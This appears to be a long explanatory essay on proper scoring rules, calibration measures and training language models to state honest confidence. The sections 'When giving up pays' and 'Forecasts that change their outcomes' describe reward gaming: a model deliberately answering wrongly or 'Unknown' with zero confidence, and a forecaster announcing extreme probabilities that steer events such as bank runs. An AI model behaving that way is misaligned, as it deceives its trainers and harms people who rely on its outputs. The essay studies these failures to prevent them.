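Unlike a calibration test, the Brier score also rewards a model for using information, and developers can train a model to improve it.

### Why honest reports get the best expected score

Suppose a forecaster's credence in rain is *p*, and it reports *q*. The Brier penalty is (1 − *q*)² if it rains and *q*² if it doesn't, so the forecaster's expected penalty is

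*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The forecaster chooses only *q*, and (*q* − *p*)² reaches its minimum of zero when *q* = *p*. A *proper scoring rule* is a penalty for probabilities whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports its own probability. The Brier score is *strictly* proper because every other report has a higher expected penalty.

Some natural-looking scores fail this test. One penalizes the gap between the report *q* and the outcome, which is 1 − *q* if it rains and *q* if it doesn't. A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 in rain expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1, so this score rewards exaggeration.

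The *log score* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Its expected value is

−*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*),

and its slope as *q* changes is (*q* − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *q*)]. The slope is negative below *p* and positive above it, so the expected penalty is again lowest at *q* = *p*. Language models learn from this score in pretraining, where the penalty at each step depends on the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The log score is much harsher than the Brier score on confident errors. Giving a probability of 0.0001 to something that happens costs 1.00 on the Brier score, which is the most anyone can lose, but 9.2 on the log score, which has no upper limit.

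For a person, *p* is a credence they already have. A model in training may have no credence to report honestly, and the score instead pushes its output towards the frequency of the outcome among the training cases it cannot tell apart. The classifier that reported a 67% risk of infection at the clinic had learned to give the predictions that a proper score rewards at its original hospital. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado add that people with identical records may still face different risks. If half of them have a risk of 0.1 and half a risk of 0.5, the best-scoring prediction for all of them is 0.3, although none of them has that risk.

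### Accuracy as the aim of belief

*Accuracy-first epistemology* is the view that accuracy is the basic good for credences, and that other norms, such as obeying the laws of probability, matter because they serve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* explains that arguments for this view differ from Dutch book arguments because they appeal to the value of the credences themselves, not to the results of acting on them.

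The philosopher James Joyce gave the best-known argument of this kind in 1998. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. Their total Brier penalty is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have a penalty of 0.50 either way. The second pair *dominates* the first, meaning it is more accurate whatever happens.

Any two credences in rain and no rain that don't add up to 1 are also dominated. If they add up to 1 + *d*, subtracting *d*/2 from each lowers the total penalty by *d*²/2 whether or not it rains. No other pair dominates a pair that does add up to 1. If another pair scored better whatever happened, someone with the original credences would expect it to score better, and strict propriety rules that out.

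A similar argument supports conditionalisation, the rule for updating on evidence. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalization*, proved that under certain conditions it is the only updating rule that maximises expected epistemic utility, a general measure of how good credences are. In the clinic where 1% of patients have an infection, someone who plans to adopt a credence of 15% after a positive test and 0.1% after a negative one expects a Brier score of about 0.009. Planning to adopt 90% after a positive test, by mistaking the share of infections the test detects for the patient's risk, raises the expected score to 0.041, which is worse.

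The dominance argument proves less than an evidentialist wants. Like the Dutch book arguments, it cannot rule out a coherent but absurd credence, such as 0.99 in infection at the clinic. Evidence can also conflict with the advice to move to a dominating pair. Suppose a forecaster has credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, and knows that the chance of rain is exactly 0.6. Every pair that dominates theirs has a credence in rain other than 0.6, so they would have to ignore what they know to adopt one. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 fit the evidence, but they score worse than the original pair if it stays dry (0.72 against 0.52).

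Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raised worries of this kind in 2012. Joyce and Richard Pettigrew, another leading defender of the accuracy-first view, replied that accuracy can justify evidential norms as well. The philosopher Christopher Meacham doubts that such replies succeed. In this example, credences of 0.6 and 0.4 have an expected penalty of 0.48, calculated using the known chance, lower than either rival's. The reply yields the right credences here, but only because it gives the known chance special authority, and most evidence doesn't come with a known chance.

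The argument also depends on the choice of score. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between a credence and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false). Credences of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation then have a total penalty of 1 whether or not the claim is true. Credences of 0.5 in each have the same total, so neither pair dominates the other. With three candidates in an election, this score even favours incoherent credences. A credence of one third in each candidate's victory gives a total penalty of 4/3 whoever wins, while a credence of zero in each gives a total of 1.

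Accuracy-first philosophers have therefore tried to show which scores really measure accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes some attempts that start from conditions that single out the Brier score, and others that lead to a wider family of strictly proper scores. One defence of propriety is that any coherent credence could be the right one for someone, such as a person who knows a coin's bias, and that this person should not expect a different credence to be more accurate. But this defence favours coherent credences before the argument has shown that they deserve it. Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, go further and argue that the requirement of propriety cannot be true within epistemic decision theory as they think it should be understood.

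Strictly proper scores can also rank the same two models differently for accuracy. Suppose ten claims are all true. A cautious model gives each a probability of 0.65, while a bold one gives 0.95 to nine of them and 0.01 to the tenth. The bold model has the better Brier score (0.100 against 0.123), but the cautious one has the better log score (0.43 against 0.51). Accuracy alone doesn't determine how much worse one large error is than many small ones, though the decisions people base on the probabilities might.

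### Training language models on a proper score

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many questions, and training makes the attempts that earn a higher reward more likely. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the model loses nothing by claiming complete confidence in a guess. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence *q* with each answer, and subtracted the Brier penalty from its reward. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

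*p* − [(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)] = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The model does best by stating *q* = *p*, which earns *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so that the model would often lack information. They trained another copy on mathematics. The table compares the reward for correctness alone with the combined reward.

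| Test questions | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.37 → 0.21 |
| Six unfamiliar datasets, same model | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| Mathematics, separate model | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.28 → 0.17 |

Changing the reward improved calibration far more than changing the prompt. When the researchers told the model trained for correctness alone to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier penalty reached 0.09 even without such an analysis.

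These figures are weaker evidence about whether the model's confidence is right for individual answers. A model that got 62% of HotpotQA answers right and gave every answer a confidence of 0.62 would be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.235. The trained model's 0.21 is only slightly better, so most of its improvement could have come from learning how often it is right on average. On unfamiliar questions, its confidence in mutually exclusive answers could still add up to more than 1. The reward scores one answer at a time, so it doesn't directly check for this incoherence.

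*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a reward that is algebraically the same. On factual questions, calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly to 35.8%. A constant confidence of 0.358 would have given a Brier score of 0.230, so the model had learned a good deal about which of its answers were right.

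#### When giving up pays

A proper score guarantees honesty when the forecaster cannot influence the event. But a model that answers questions chooses its answer, so it can change *p*, the probability that the answer is correct, as well as *q*, the confidence it reports. If the Brier penalty is the whole reward, an honest model has an expected reward of −*p*(1 − *p*). It can get the maximum of zero by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. If the reward also includes one point for a correct answer but the penalty is doubled, the honest model's expected reward is *p*(2*p* − 1). This is negative when *p* is between zero and one half, so on hard questions the model still gets more reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

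*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports both problems in a model with 3 billion parameters. When the Brier or log score was the whole reward, the model's accuracy fell almost to zero on all four datasets. On the hardest questions in a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, a doubled Brier penalty cut accuracy from 21.0% to 9.6%, while the single penalty that Damani and colleagues used left it at 20.3%. With the doubled penalty, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. But on one mathematics dataset, the doubled penalty barely changed accuracy even on hard questions, so training doesn't always lead a model to exploit a flaw in the reward.

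#### A good reward and poor learning

Damani and colleagues' proof shows which answers and confidence levels would earn the highest reward, but training may not produce them. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained another small model, Qwen3-8B, and report in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that the Brier penalty cut its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition from 40.0% to 32.8%. They explain that a model's more confident answers also tend to be its better ones, so training it to be less overconfident can also make right answers less likely. However, the competition has only 30 problems, and average accuracy over five tests fell by 0.9 points. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports that accuracy on mathematics fell by 0.6 and 2.0 points for two Qwen models and by 7.4 points for a Llama model. On unfamiliar questions, the penalty roughly halved all three models' calibration errors but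 still left them at 0.20 to 0.28.

Both teams' remedies improved calibration, but neither reward is proper. Ma and colleagues rewarded the answer and the confidence separately, which restored accuracy on the competition to 41.6%. Tan and colleagues point out that Ma's confidence reward is improper. It is based on the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target, which is a weighted average of the model's success rate on the question and whether this answer was right (1 or 0). With equal weights and a success rate of 70%, the target is 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones. A model that couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would do best to state 0.85, even though it is right only 70% of the time.

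Lee and Lee also asked for the model's confidence in its reasoning, and added penalties that depend on it. By contrast, these penalties reward the model for understating its confidence in its answer. If both have a weight of 1, a model that is right half the time does best to state a confidence of 0.4. The penalties may still help with overconfident models.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that before reinforcement learning, the three models they examined gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses. This creates a different obstacle, because reinforcement learning changes the probability of a response only when the model produces it. A model that almost never writes "0.3" therefore gets little chance to learn when 0.3 would be right. After training with the Brier penalty,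 Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence (2026)* describes a more extreme case. During 437 steps of training with a similar reward, a model's average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while its accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. The researchers had tuned this run only lightly, so it shows that the method can fail but not how often it does.

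Wang and colleagues' solution was to show the model a wider range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 answers to each question and set the target confidence for each answer halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). For a question with a success rate of 40%, right answers get a target of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2, which average to 0.4 across all the answers. This first stage reduced the final calibration error from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects, without reducing average accuracy. A proper score therefore seems able to teach useful confidence if the model tries enough different values, although Wang and colleagues tested only models with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

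### Forecasts that change their outcomes

Some forecasts influence the event they predict. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose AI system forecasts bank runs, and whose readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. In a simple version, announcing a probability *q* makes the actual probability of a run *p* = 0.1 + 0.8*q*. The expected Brier score is then 0.1 + 0.6*q*(1 − *q*).

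| Announced probability | Actual probability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.2125 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.2125 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Only a forecast of 0.5 matches the resulting probability, yet it has the worst expected score. The expected score includes the term *p*(1 − *p*), which measures how unpredictable the event is. A forecaster normally cannot change this term, but here announcing 0 or 1 makes the event much more predictable, which outweighs the error of 0.10 in the forecast. Announcing 0 and 1 also get the same expected score, although a run is nine times as likely after a forecast of 1 as after a forecast of 0. The log score has the same flaw, since announcing about 0.04 has an expected penalty of 0.46, compared with 0.69 for announcing 0.5.

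Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the problem affects every strictly proper score. For each one, there are cases where only one forecast would be honest but a different one scores better. They also simulated forecasts of five possible outcomes, with the forecast's influence on the probabilities chosen at random. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the probabilities it produced.

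A system that announces 0 may still have a credence of 0.10 in a run, in which case its report is dishonest but its credence is correct. The philosopher Hilary Greaves has described cases in which the credence itself changes the world. Emily sees a child in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse and can read her mind, and each will come out to play with probability 1 − *c*/2, where *c* is Emily's credence that there is a child in front of her. If she is certain that the child is there, each of the others has a 50% chance of coming out, and her best expected total Brier penalty is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she is certain that no child is there, she incurs a penalty of 1 for that mistake, but she can be certain that the other ten will come out, so her total is 1. Emily would therefore be most accurate overall if she were certain that the child she sees is not there.

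#### Can honesty be restored?

A natural reply is that credences should fit the world, and that changing the world to fit them doesn't count. Emily should then compare possible credences while holding the other children's behaviour fixed, and she does best by being certain about the child in front of her. Perdomo and colleagues drew a similar distinction in 2020 for *performative prediction*, in which predictions affect what they predict. A prediction is *performatively optimal* if it scores best when its influence on the outcome is included, and *performatively stable* if it is the best prediction of the outcomes it produces. In the bank example, 0 and 1 are optimal and only 0.5 is stable.

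This reply gives the right answer about Emily and the bank, but it is awkward for anyone who values only accuracy, because it requires them to ignore accuracy they could gain. Greaves found that a version of the reply handles most but not all of her cases.

The training method can determine which forecasts the model learns to give. A developer who starts with a forecast of 0 and repeatedly refits the bank model to the results of its last forecast will get forecasts of 0.10, 0.18, 0.244 and so on, approaching 0.5. Reinforcement learning that published forecasts, waited for the results and rewarded good scores would instead favour forecasts of 0 or 1.

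Even a stable forecast can be harmful. In Oesterheld and colleagues' version of the bank example, three forecasts are honest: 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Repeated refitting leads to 0.1 from any starting point below 0.6, and to 0.9 from any starting point above it. The developer's starting forecast therefore determines whether a bank run is unlikely or very likely, and honesty gives no reason to prefer the low forecast to the high one.

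Changing the score can also help when there are only two outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the forecast's influence has a known limit, some proper score makes the best report as close to honest as one likes. Suppose the forecaster receives e^(80*q*)(81 − 80*q*) if a run happens and e^(80*q*)(1 − 80*q*) if it doesn't. This reward is proper for ordinary events, and for the bank its best report is 0.55, which produces an actual probability of 0.54. But a small error near 0.6 loses about 3,000 times as much reward as the same error near 0.5, so a model trained on this reward might learn little about lower probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every score with this guarantee has a similar imbalance, and that no score can provide the guarantee for three outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructs scores that remove the incentive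 to manipulate in a model of forecasting that includes audits.

Sometimes there is no honest single forecast to reward, because any number the model announces will be wrong. In the earlier example, treatment cut patients' risk of serious illness from 0.7 to 0.2. If doctors treat only patients whose announced risk is at least 0.5, announcing 0.5 or more makes the risk 0.2, and announcing less leaves it at 0.7. The model can instead give two numbers, 0.7 without treatment and 0.2 with it, which are also the numbers the doctor needs.

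*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions (2025)* studies such conditional forecasts. It notes that most work on scoring rules assumes that forecasts do not affect outcomes, an assumption John McCarthy made explicit in 1956. Conditional forecasts avoid the contradiction, but they are harder to check. If doctors always treat such patients, no outcome will test the 0.7, and a model could state any number above the threshold without affecting its score. To check the forecast, the hospital would need records from before doctors used the model, or a trial that assigned treatment at random.

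## Should probabilities be judged by the decisions they support?

Under any proper scoring rule, a forecaster expects to score best by reporting its own probability, but the rules differ in how heavily they penalize each error. One way to choose among them is to consider how much the errors harm people who act on the forecasts.

Suppose a missed infection does nine times as much harm as a needless course of antibiotics. If a patient's probability of infection is *p*, leaving her untreated does 9*p* units of harm on average and treating her does 1 − *p*, where one unit is the harm from a needless course. Doctors should therefore treat her if *p* is above 0.1.

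A model reports a 0.9 probability of infection for a group of patients of whom 60% are infected. Doctors would also treat these patients if the model reported 0.6, so the error does no harm. For another group, of whom 8% are infected, the model reports 0.12. This error leads doctors to treat these patients, with an expected loss of 0.92 each, compared with 0.72 if they were left untreated. Yet the harmless error adds 0.09 per patient to the Brier score, far more than the 0.0016 added by the harmful one.

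An error matters for this decision only if it puts the reported probability on the wrong side of 0.1. For a surgeon who operates only when the risk is above 0.75, reporting 0.9 instead of 0.6 leads to needless operations. Reporting 0.12 instead of 0.08 would change the first decision but not the surgeon's.

### Scoring rules as mixtures of decisions

In 1989, the statistician Mark Schervish proved that proper scoring rules are weighted mixtures of decisions like these. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) sets out the construction. Any choice between acting and not acting on a claim can be described by a threshold *t* and a stake *W*. Wrongly failing to act incurs a loss of (1 − *t*)*W*, and wrongly acting incurs a loss of *tW*. The treatment decision has a threshold of 0.1 and a stake of 10, which gives losses of 9 and 1.

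Someone who does not yet know which decision they will face can give each threshold a weight *m*(*t*), which combines how likely it is with how much would be at stake. If the claim is true, a report of *q* leads to the wrong action at every threshold above *q*. If the claim is false, it leads to the wrong action at every threshold below *q*. The penalties are therefore

∫ (1 − *t*) *m*(*t*) d*t*, from *q* to 1, if the claim is true, and

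∫ *t* *m*(*t*) d*t*, from 0 to *q*, if it is false.

Setting *m*(*t*) = 2 gives (1 − *q*)² and *q*², which is the Brier score. Setting *m*(*t*) = 1/[*t*(1 − *t*)] gives −ln *q* and −ln(1 − *q*), which is the log score.

On this view, a misreport worsens the forecaster's expected score because it leads to the wrong action at every threshold between the forecaster's credence and the report. The score is strictly proper as long as it gives some weight to every range of thresholds.

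The Brier and log scores ranked the bold and cautious models differently because the log score puts much more weight on decisions that depend on very small or very large probabilities. For the true claim that the bold model gave a probability of 0.01, decisions with thresholds between 0.01 and 0.1 account for half of the log penalty but 17% of the Brier penalty.

Levinstein uses the theorem to interpret the value of accuracy. On this view, a credence is valuable because of the decisions it may lead to, and a proper score summarises the expected losses before anyone knows what those decisions will be. The right score therefore depends on the subject. For rain, most plans depend on whether the chance is above or below about 50%, so the score should give most weight to thresholds in the middle. For a house fire, small probabilities matter, because a credence of 0.01 justifies far more insurance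 than one of 0.0001. But nobody acts differently on a chance of one in a million than on one in ten million, so even the log score fits imperfectly.

Levinstein does not claim to refute the accuracy-first view, and the practical account has its own limits. It assumes people already have coherent credences, so it can't replace Joyce's argument for coherence. It also assumes credences do not affect the events they concern, which excludes cases like the bank run. And it implies that an insurer and a picnicker with the same evidence may be right to measure the accuracy of the same credence differently.

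### What miscalibration costs

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, measure miscalibration by how much better a decision-maker would do by replacing each of a model's probabilities with the frequency observed when the model gave that probability. For a single decision, this improvement is the *calibration fixed decision loss*. The *calibration decision loss* (CDL) is the largest such improvement over all decisions whose payoffs span a range of at most 1. Without this limit, raising the stakes could make the loss arbitrarily large. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) explains that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no decision-maker could gain from this replacement.

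In Hu and Wu's example, a forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain on half of all days and a 60% chance on the other half. It actually rains on 20% of the days in the first group and 80% in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.2. But someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% loses nothing from this error, because they would make the same choices with corrected forecasts.

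A gambler offered bets on or against rain that win 0.39 or lose 0.61 could lose much more from the same forecasts. On a forecast of 0.4, a bet against rain has an expected result of −0.01, so the gambler declines it. But the bet would have won 0.19 on average, and so would a bet on rain on the other days. No decision with payoffs in this range could lose more than 0.20 a day, so the CDL is 0.20.

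Hu and Wu prove that the CDL is at most twice the ECE and at least its square. The CDL is often much smaller than the ECE. If forecasts are spread evenly over 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and each is off by 0.1, the ECE is 0.1. Someone who wins 1 for correctly guessing whether it will rain loses at most 0.02 per guess on average, because only forecasts within 0.1 of 0.5 can lead to the wrong guess. Hu and Wu also give a randomised forecasting method that reduces the CDL over time faster than any method can reduce the ECE. Their result excludes the unbounded log score, but *Simultaneous Swap Regret Minimization via KL-Calibration* (2025) provides a method that covers it.

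### No worse than a flat forecast

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) considers a forecaster who doesn't know who will use the forecasts. It compares each user's results with what that user would have achieved if every forecast had been the overall rate. The *U-calibration error* is the largest shortfall for any user with bounded payoffs. If it is close to zero, no such user would have done much better by ignoring the individual forecasts and relying on the overall rate.

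The table compares three models on 100 patients, 50 of whom have an infection. The flat model gives every patient a probability of 0.5. The overconfident model, based on an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, gives 40 infected and 10 uninfected patients a probability of 1, and everyone else 0. The timid model, based on an example from Hu and Wu, gives every infected patient 0.75 and every uninfected patient 0.25. Doctors treat patients whose probability is above 0.1, with the same costs of 9 and 1.

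| Model | Brier score | ECE | Total harm | Total harm after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.25 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Overconfident | 0.20 | 0.20 | 100 | 50 |
| Timid | 0.06 | 0.25 | 50 | 0 |

The overconfident model has a better Brier score than the flat model but leads to twice as much harm, because doctors miss ten infections. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that every bounded proper score has this problem, since some forecasts score the same as the flat forecast but leave some user much worse off.

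The timid model has the worst ECE of the three, although it separates infected from uninfected patients perfectly. Its U-calibration error is zero because every user does at least as well with it as with the flat model. But these doctors still treat everyone, and recalibrating 0.75 to 1 and 0.25 to 0 would prevent all the harm. Unlike the U-calibration error, the CDL includes this missed benefit.

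A U-calibrated model therefore gives every user a modest guarantee. The guarantee is also easier to check than it sounds. Bounded scores are mixtures of threshold decisions, so the worst threshold decision gives the U-calibration error to within a factor of two.

### More outcomes and limited data

Calibration is much harder to check when there are more than two outcomes. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) discusses a model that gives probabilities for seven skin conditions. Full calibration requires that, among all cases given the same seven probabilities, each condition occurs as often as predicted. The data needed to check this grows exponentially with the number of conditions.

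*Decision calibration* instead requires that users can correctly predict their own losses. For every loss function ℓ and decision rule δ in a chosen set,

E[ℓ(*ŷ*, δ(*p*))] = E[ℓ(*y*, δ(*p*))],

where *p* is the model's set of probabilities, *ŷ* is a random outcome with those probabilities and *y* is the actual outcome. The overconfident model fails this test. It gives only 0 and 1, so doctors who trust it expect no harm at all, but the actual harm is 100. The flat model passes, because doctors expect a harm of 50 and get 50. When a model passes, no user in the set can do better by adopting a rule that suits another user's losses.

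If users choose among a limited number of actions, decision calibration needs far less data than full calibration. But *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even for two actions. Zhao and colleagues used an approximation.

They tested it on a classifier for images of skin conditions. A hospital choosing between treatment and no treatment would have suffered much larger losses than the classifier's probabilities implied, but recalibration almost closed the gap. Recalibration also reduced the gap across 500 randomly generated loss functions, though the losses fell only slightly. It would therefore mainly help a hospital plan for its losses, and would improve its decisions only slightly. The guarantee holds on average over patients, so the hospital cannot offer it to an individual patient.

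Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) prove in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* that, even with two outcomes, no finite amount of data is enough in general to measure the CDL. For example, a model might give each of 1,000 patients a slightly different probability. Replacing each probability with that patient's own result would look like a perfect correction, but it would not help predict the next patient's result.

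Gopalan and colleagues therefore limit which corrections count. If corrections must keep patients in the same order of risk, a manageable amount of data is enough. Requiring corrections to be smooth, so that similar probabilities stay similar, does not solve the problem.

A common recalibration method called *pool adjacent violators* never reverses the order of the reported risks. Suppose three groups of equal size have reported risks of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and infection rates of 10%, 40% and 30%. The last two rates are in the wrong order, so the method merges those groups and gives both 0.35. Gopalan and colleagues prove that this method does about as well as the best order-preserving correction for every proper score at once. A developer can therefore recalibrate a model this way without knowing its users' losses.

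### Replacing an old model

A hospital that buys a new model needs to know that it will not lose anything the old one provided. A forecaster *calibeats* another if its Brier score is at least as good as the other's would be after perfect recalibration. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that a forecaster can calibeat another on the Brier score but not on a different proper score, even if both are perfectly calibrated.

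The treatment decision shows how this can happen. Of 100 patients, 32 have an infection. The old model gives 40 patients a probability of 0.05, and 2 of them are infected. It gives the other 60 a probability of 0.5, and 30 of them are infected. The new model gives 20 patients a probability of 0.8 and 80 patients a probability of 0.2, and 16 in each group are infected. The new model has the better Brier score (0.160 against 0.169). But doctors who use it treat everyone, which causes 68 needless treatments. With the old model, they leave 40 patients untreated, and the total harm is equivalent to 48 needless treatments. The new model is better at finding patients who are very likely to be infected, but doctors would treat those patients anyway.

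Under Foster and Hart's remedy, *complete calibeating*, the new model in this example would have to score at least as well as a forecaster who sorted patients by both models' outputs and gave each combination its observed rate of infection. This guarantee holds for every bounded proper score, so users could discard the old model without loss. Calibration doesn't need this remedy, because if the miscalibration part of the Brier score shrinks to zero, so does the corresponding part of every other bounded proper score.

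### Do standard measures pick useful models?

In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) examine which common measures rank models by their usefulness. They call a measure *decision-aligned* if it ranks models in the same order as their average usefulness under some weighting of decisions. For threshold decisions, the Brier and log scores are decision-aligned, with the weights that Levinstein describes. The share of correct yes-or-no predictions is also decision-aligned, but only with all the weight on a threshold of 0.5, which treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad.

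The ECE does not correspond to any weighting. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of infection to one infected patient and one uninfected patient. If the uninfected patient gets 0.5, the ECE is lowest when the infected patient also gets 0.5, because half of the patients with that probability are then infected. If the uninfected patient gets 0.1, the ECE is lower when the infected patient gets 0.9 than when she gets 0.5. The harm from treating or not treating one patient does not depend on another patient's probability in this way.

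Schneider and colleagues call the weights behind the standard scores "pathological", including the Brier score's equal weights. That seems too harsh for the Brier score, since equal weights are reasonable for a developer who knows nothing about the users. Schneider and colleagues propose choosing plausible weights for a type of decision and building a proper score from them.

They tested this approach on a wind farm that has to bid a day ahead to supply electricity and pays penalties if its output differs from the bid. They ranked forecasting models by various measures and compared each ranking with the ranking by the farm's payoffs. Their measure of agreement runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The median was −0.24 for the ECE and −0.16 for the log score, so models that looked better on these measures tended to earn less. Two decision-based scores each had a median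 of 0.16.

An agreement of 0.16 is still weak. The score and the payoffs put about 58% of pairs of models in the same order, when chance would give 50%. The results also varied widely, and agreement was sometimes negative for both decision-based scores. The experiment is therefore better evidence that standard measures can mislead than that the new scores can reliably find the best model. Schneider and colleagues report more reliable agreement in two studies of lending.

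### One user or many?

A developer who builds a model for one hospital that offers one treatment has good reason to tailor it to that decision. Only the treatment threshold of 0.1 matters, so effort spent distinguishing a risk of 0.6 from one of 0.9 is wasted. The developer can train and test the model with a score that gives most weight to thresholds near 0.1.

However, a known user's losses can change. Zhao and colleagues point out that a hospital may gain or lose access to treatments, and that one company may supply many hospitals whose treatment options differ. If a gentler antibiotic halved the harm of needless treatment, the threshold would fall from 10% to about 5%, and a model tailored to the old threshold might perform poorly at the new one. In the extreme case, a model could report only 0 for "do not treat" and 1 for "treat". It might serve the original decision perfectly, but it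 would be useless at other thresholds and to a patient who wants to know her risk.

Users can also need different kinds of information. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, shows that someone who wants the best average result needs the probabilities of all the outcomes. Someone who wants the best result they can guarantee with, say, 95% probability can rely on a suitable set of outcomes that contains the true one with that probability. For example, if a patient's illness is bacterial with probability 0.60, viral with probability 0.37 and fungal with probability 0.03, a cautious doctor could compare each treatment's worst result if the illness is bacterial or viral, and choose the treatment for which that result is best. But this guarantee doesn't limit how bad the result could be if the illness is fungal.

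A calibrated probability lets each user apply their own threshold. As Gopalan and Hu explain, people with no other information should act on a calibrated forecast as if it were the true probability, and their average loss will then be what they expect. This doesn't make the forecast useful, since the same is true of the flat model. Worst-case measures have a different weakness, because they may depend on a decision that nobody faces. Schneider and colleagues add that guarantees with a margin of error can't be used to rank two models that differ by less than the margin.

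A developer with many users should therefore provide informative, calibrated probabilities, and each hospital should check them against its own losses before relying on them. Tailoring probabilities to a decision is reasonable when the user is known and the decision is unlikely to change, provided the developer says what the probabilities are for.

### A standard for credences or for effort?

If the evidence supports a 0.08 risk of infection, a credence of 0.08 has the best expected score under every proper scoring rule, however the rule weights different errors. Changing the weights, for example because the hospital has bought a new drug, changes how heavily each error is penalized, but it doesn't change the patient's risk or make a different credence correct.

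The decision-relevant standard is also too permissive as a norm on credences. Even if the evidence clearly supports 0.6, the treatment decision alone gives no reason to prefer 0.6 to 0.9, because doctors treat in both cases. Levinstein's pragmatist can reply that nobody is certain to face only one decision, and that any weight on thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9 makes 0.6 better. This gives the right answer, but it means judging the credence by every possible use instead of the one at hand.

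The standard is more useful as a guide to which errors to reduce, since no developer or hospital can eliminate them all. Suppose a hospital can give only one of two patients a perfect test for an infection. Their risks of infection are 0.6 and 0.08, and we count the harm of a needless treatment as 1 and of a missed infection as 9. Testing a patient improves the expected Brier score by *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.24 for the first patient and 0.07 for the second. But without a test, doctors will treat the first patient, so testing her can only prevent a needless treatment, an expected benefit of 0.40. They won't treat the second patient, so testing her can prevent a missed infection, an expected benefit of 0.72. The hospital should test the second patient, even though her result is much easier to predict.

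## Should the stakes change a model's credence, or only what it does?

A hospital that treats anyone with more than a 10% risk of infection uses the evidence to estimate each patient's risk, and the harms of missed infections and unnecessary treatment to set the threshold. Some philosophers argue that nobody can do science, or build a predictive model, without judging how bad its errors would be. Others argue that the stakes affect what it is rational to believe.

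### Inductive risk

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argues that scientists make ethical judgements in the course of their reasoning, and not only when they choose what to study. His premise is that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argues that how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient takes much more confidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*, credits Carl Hempel with the term *inductive risk*, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

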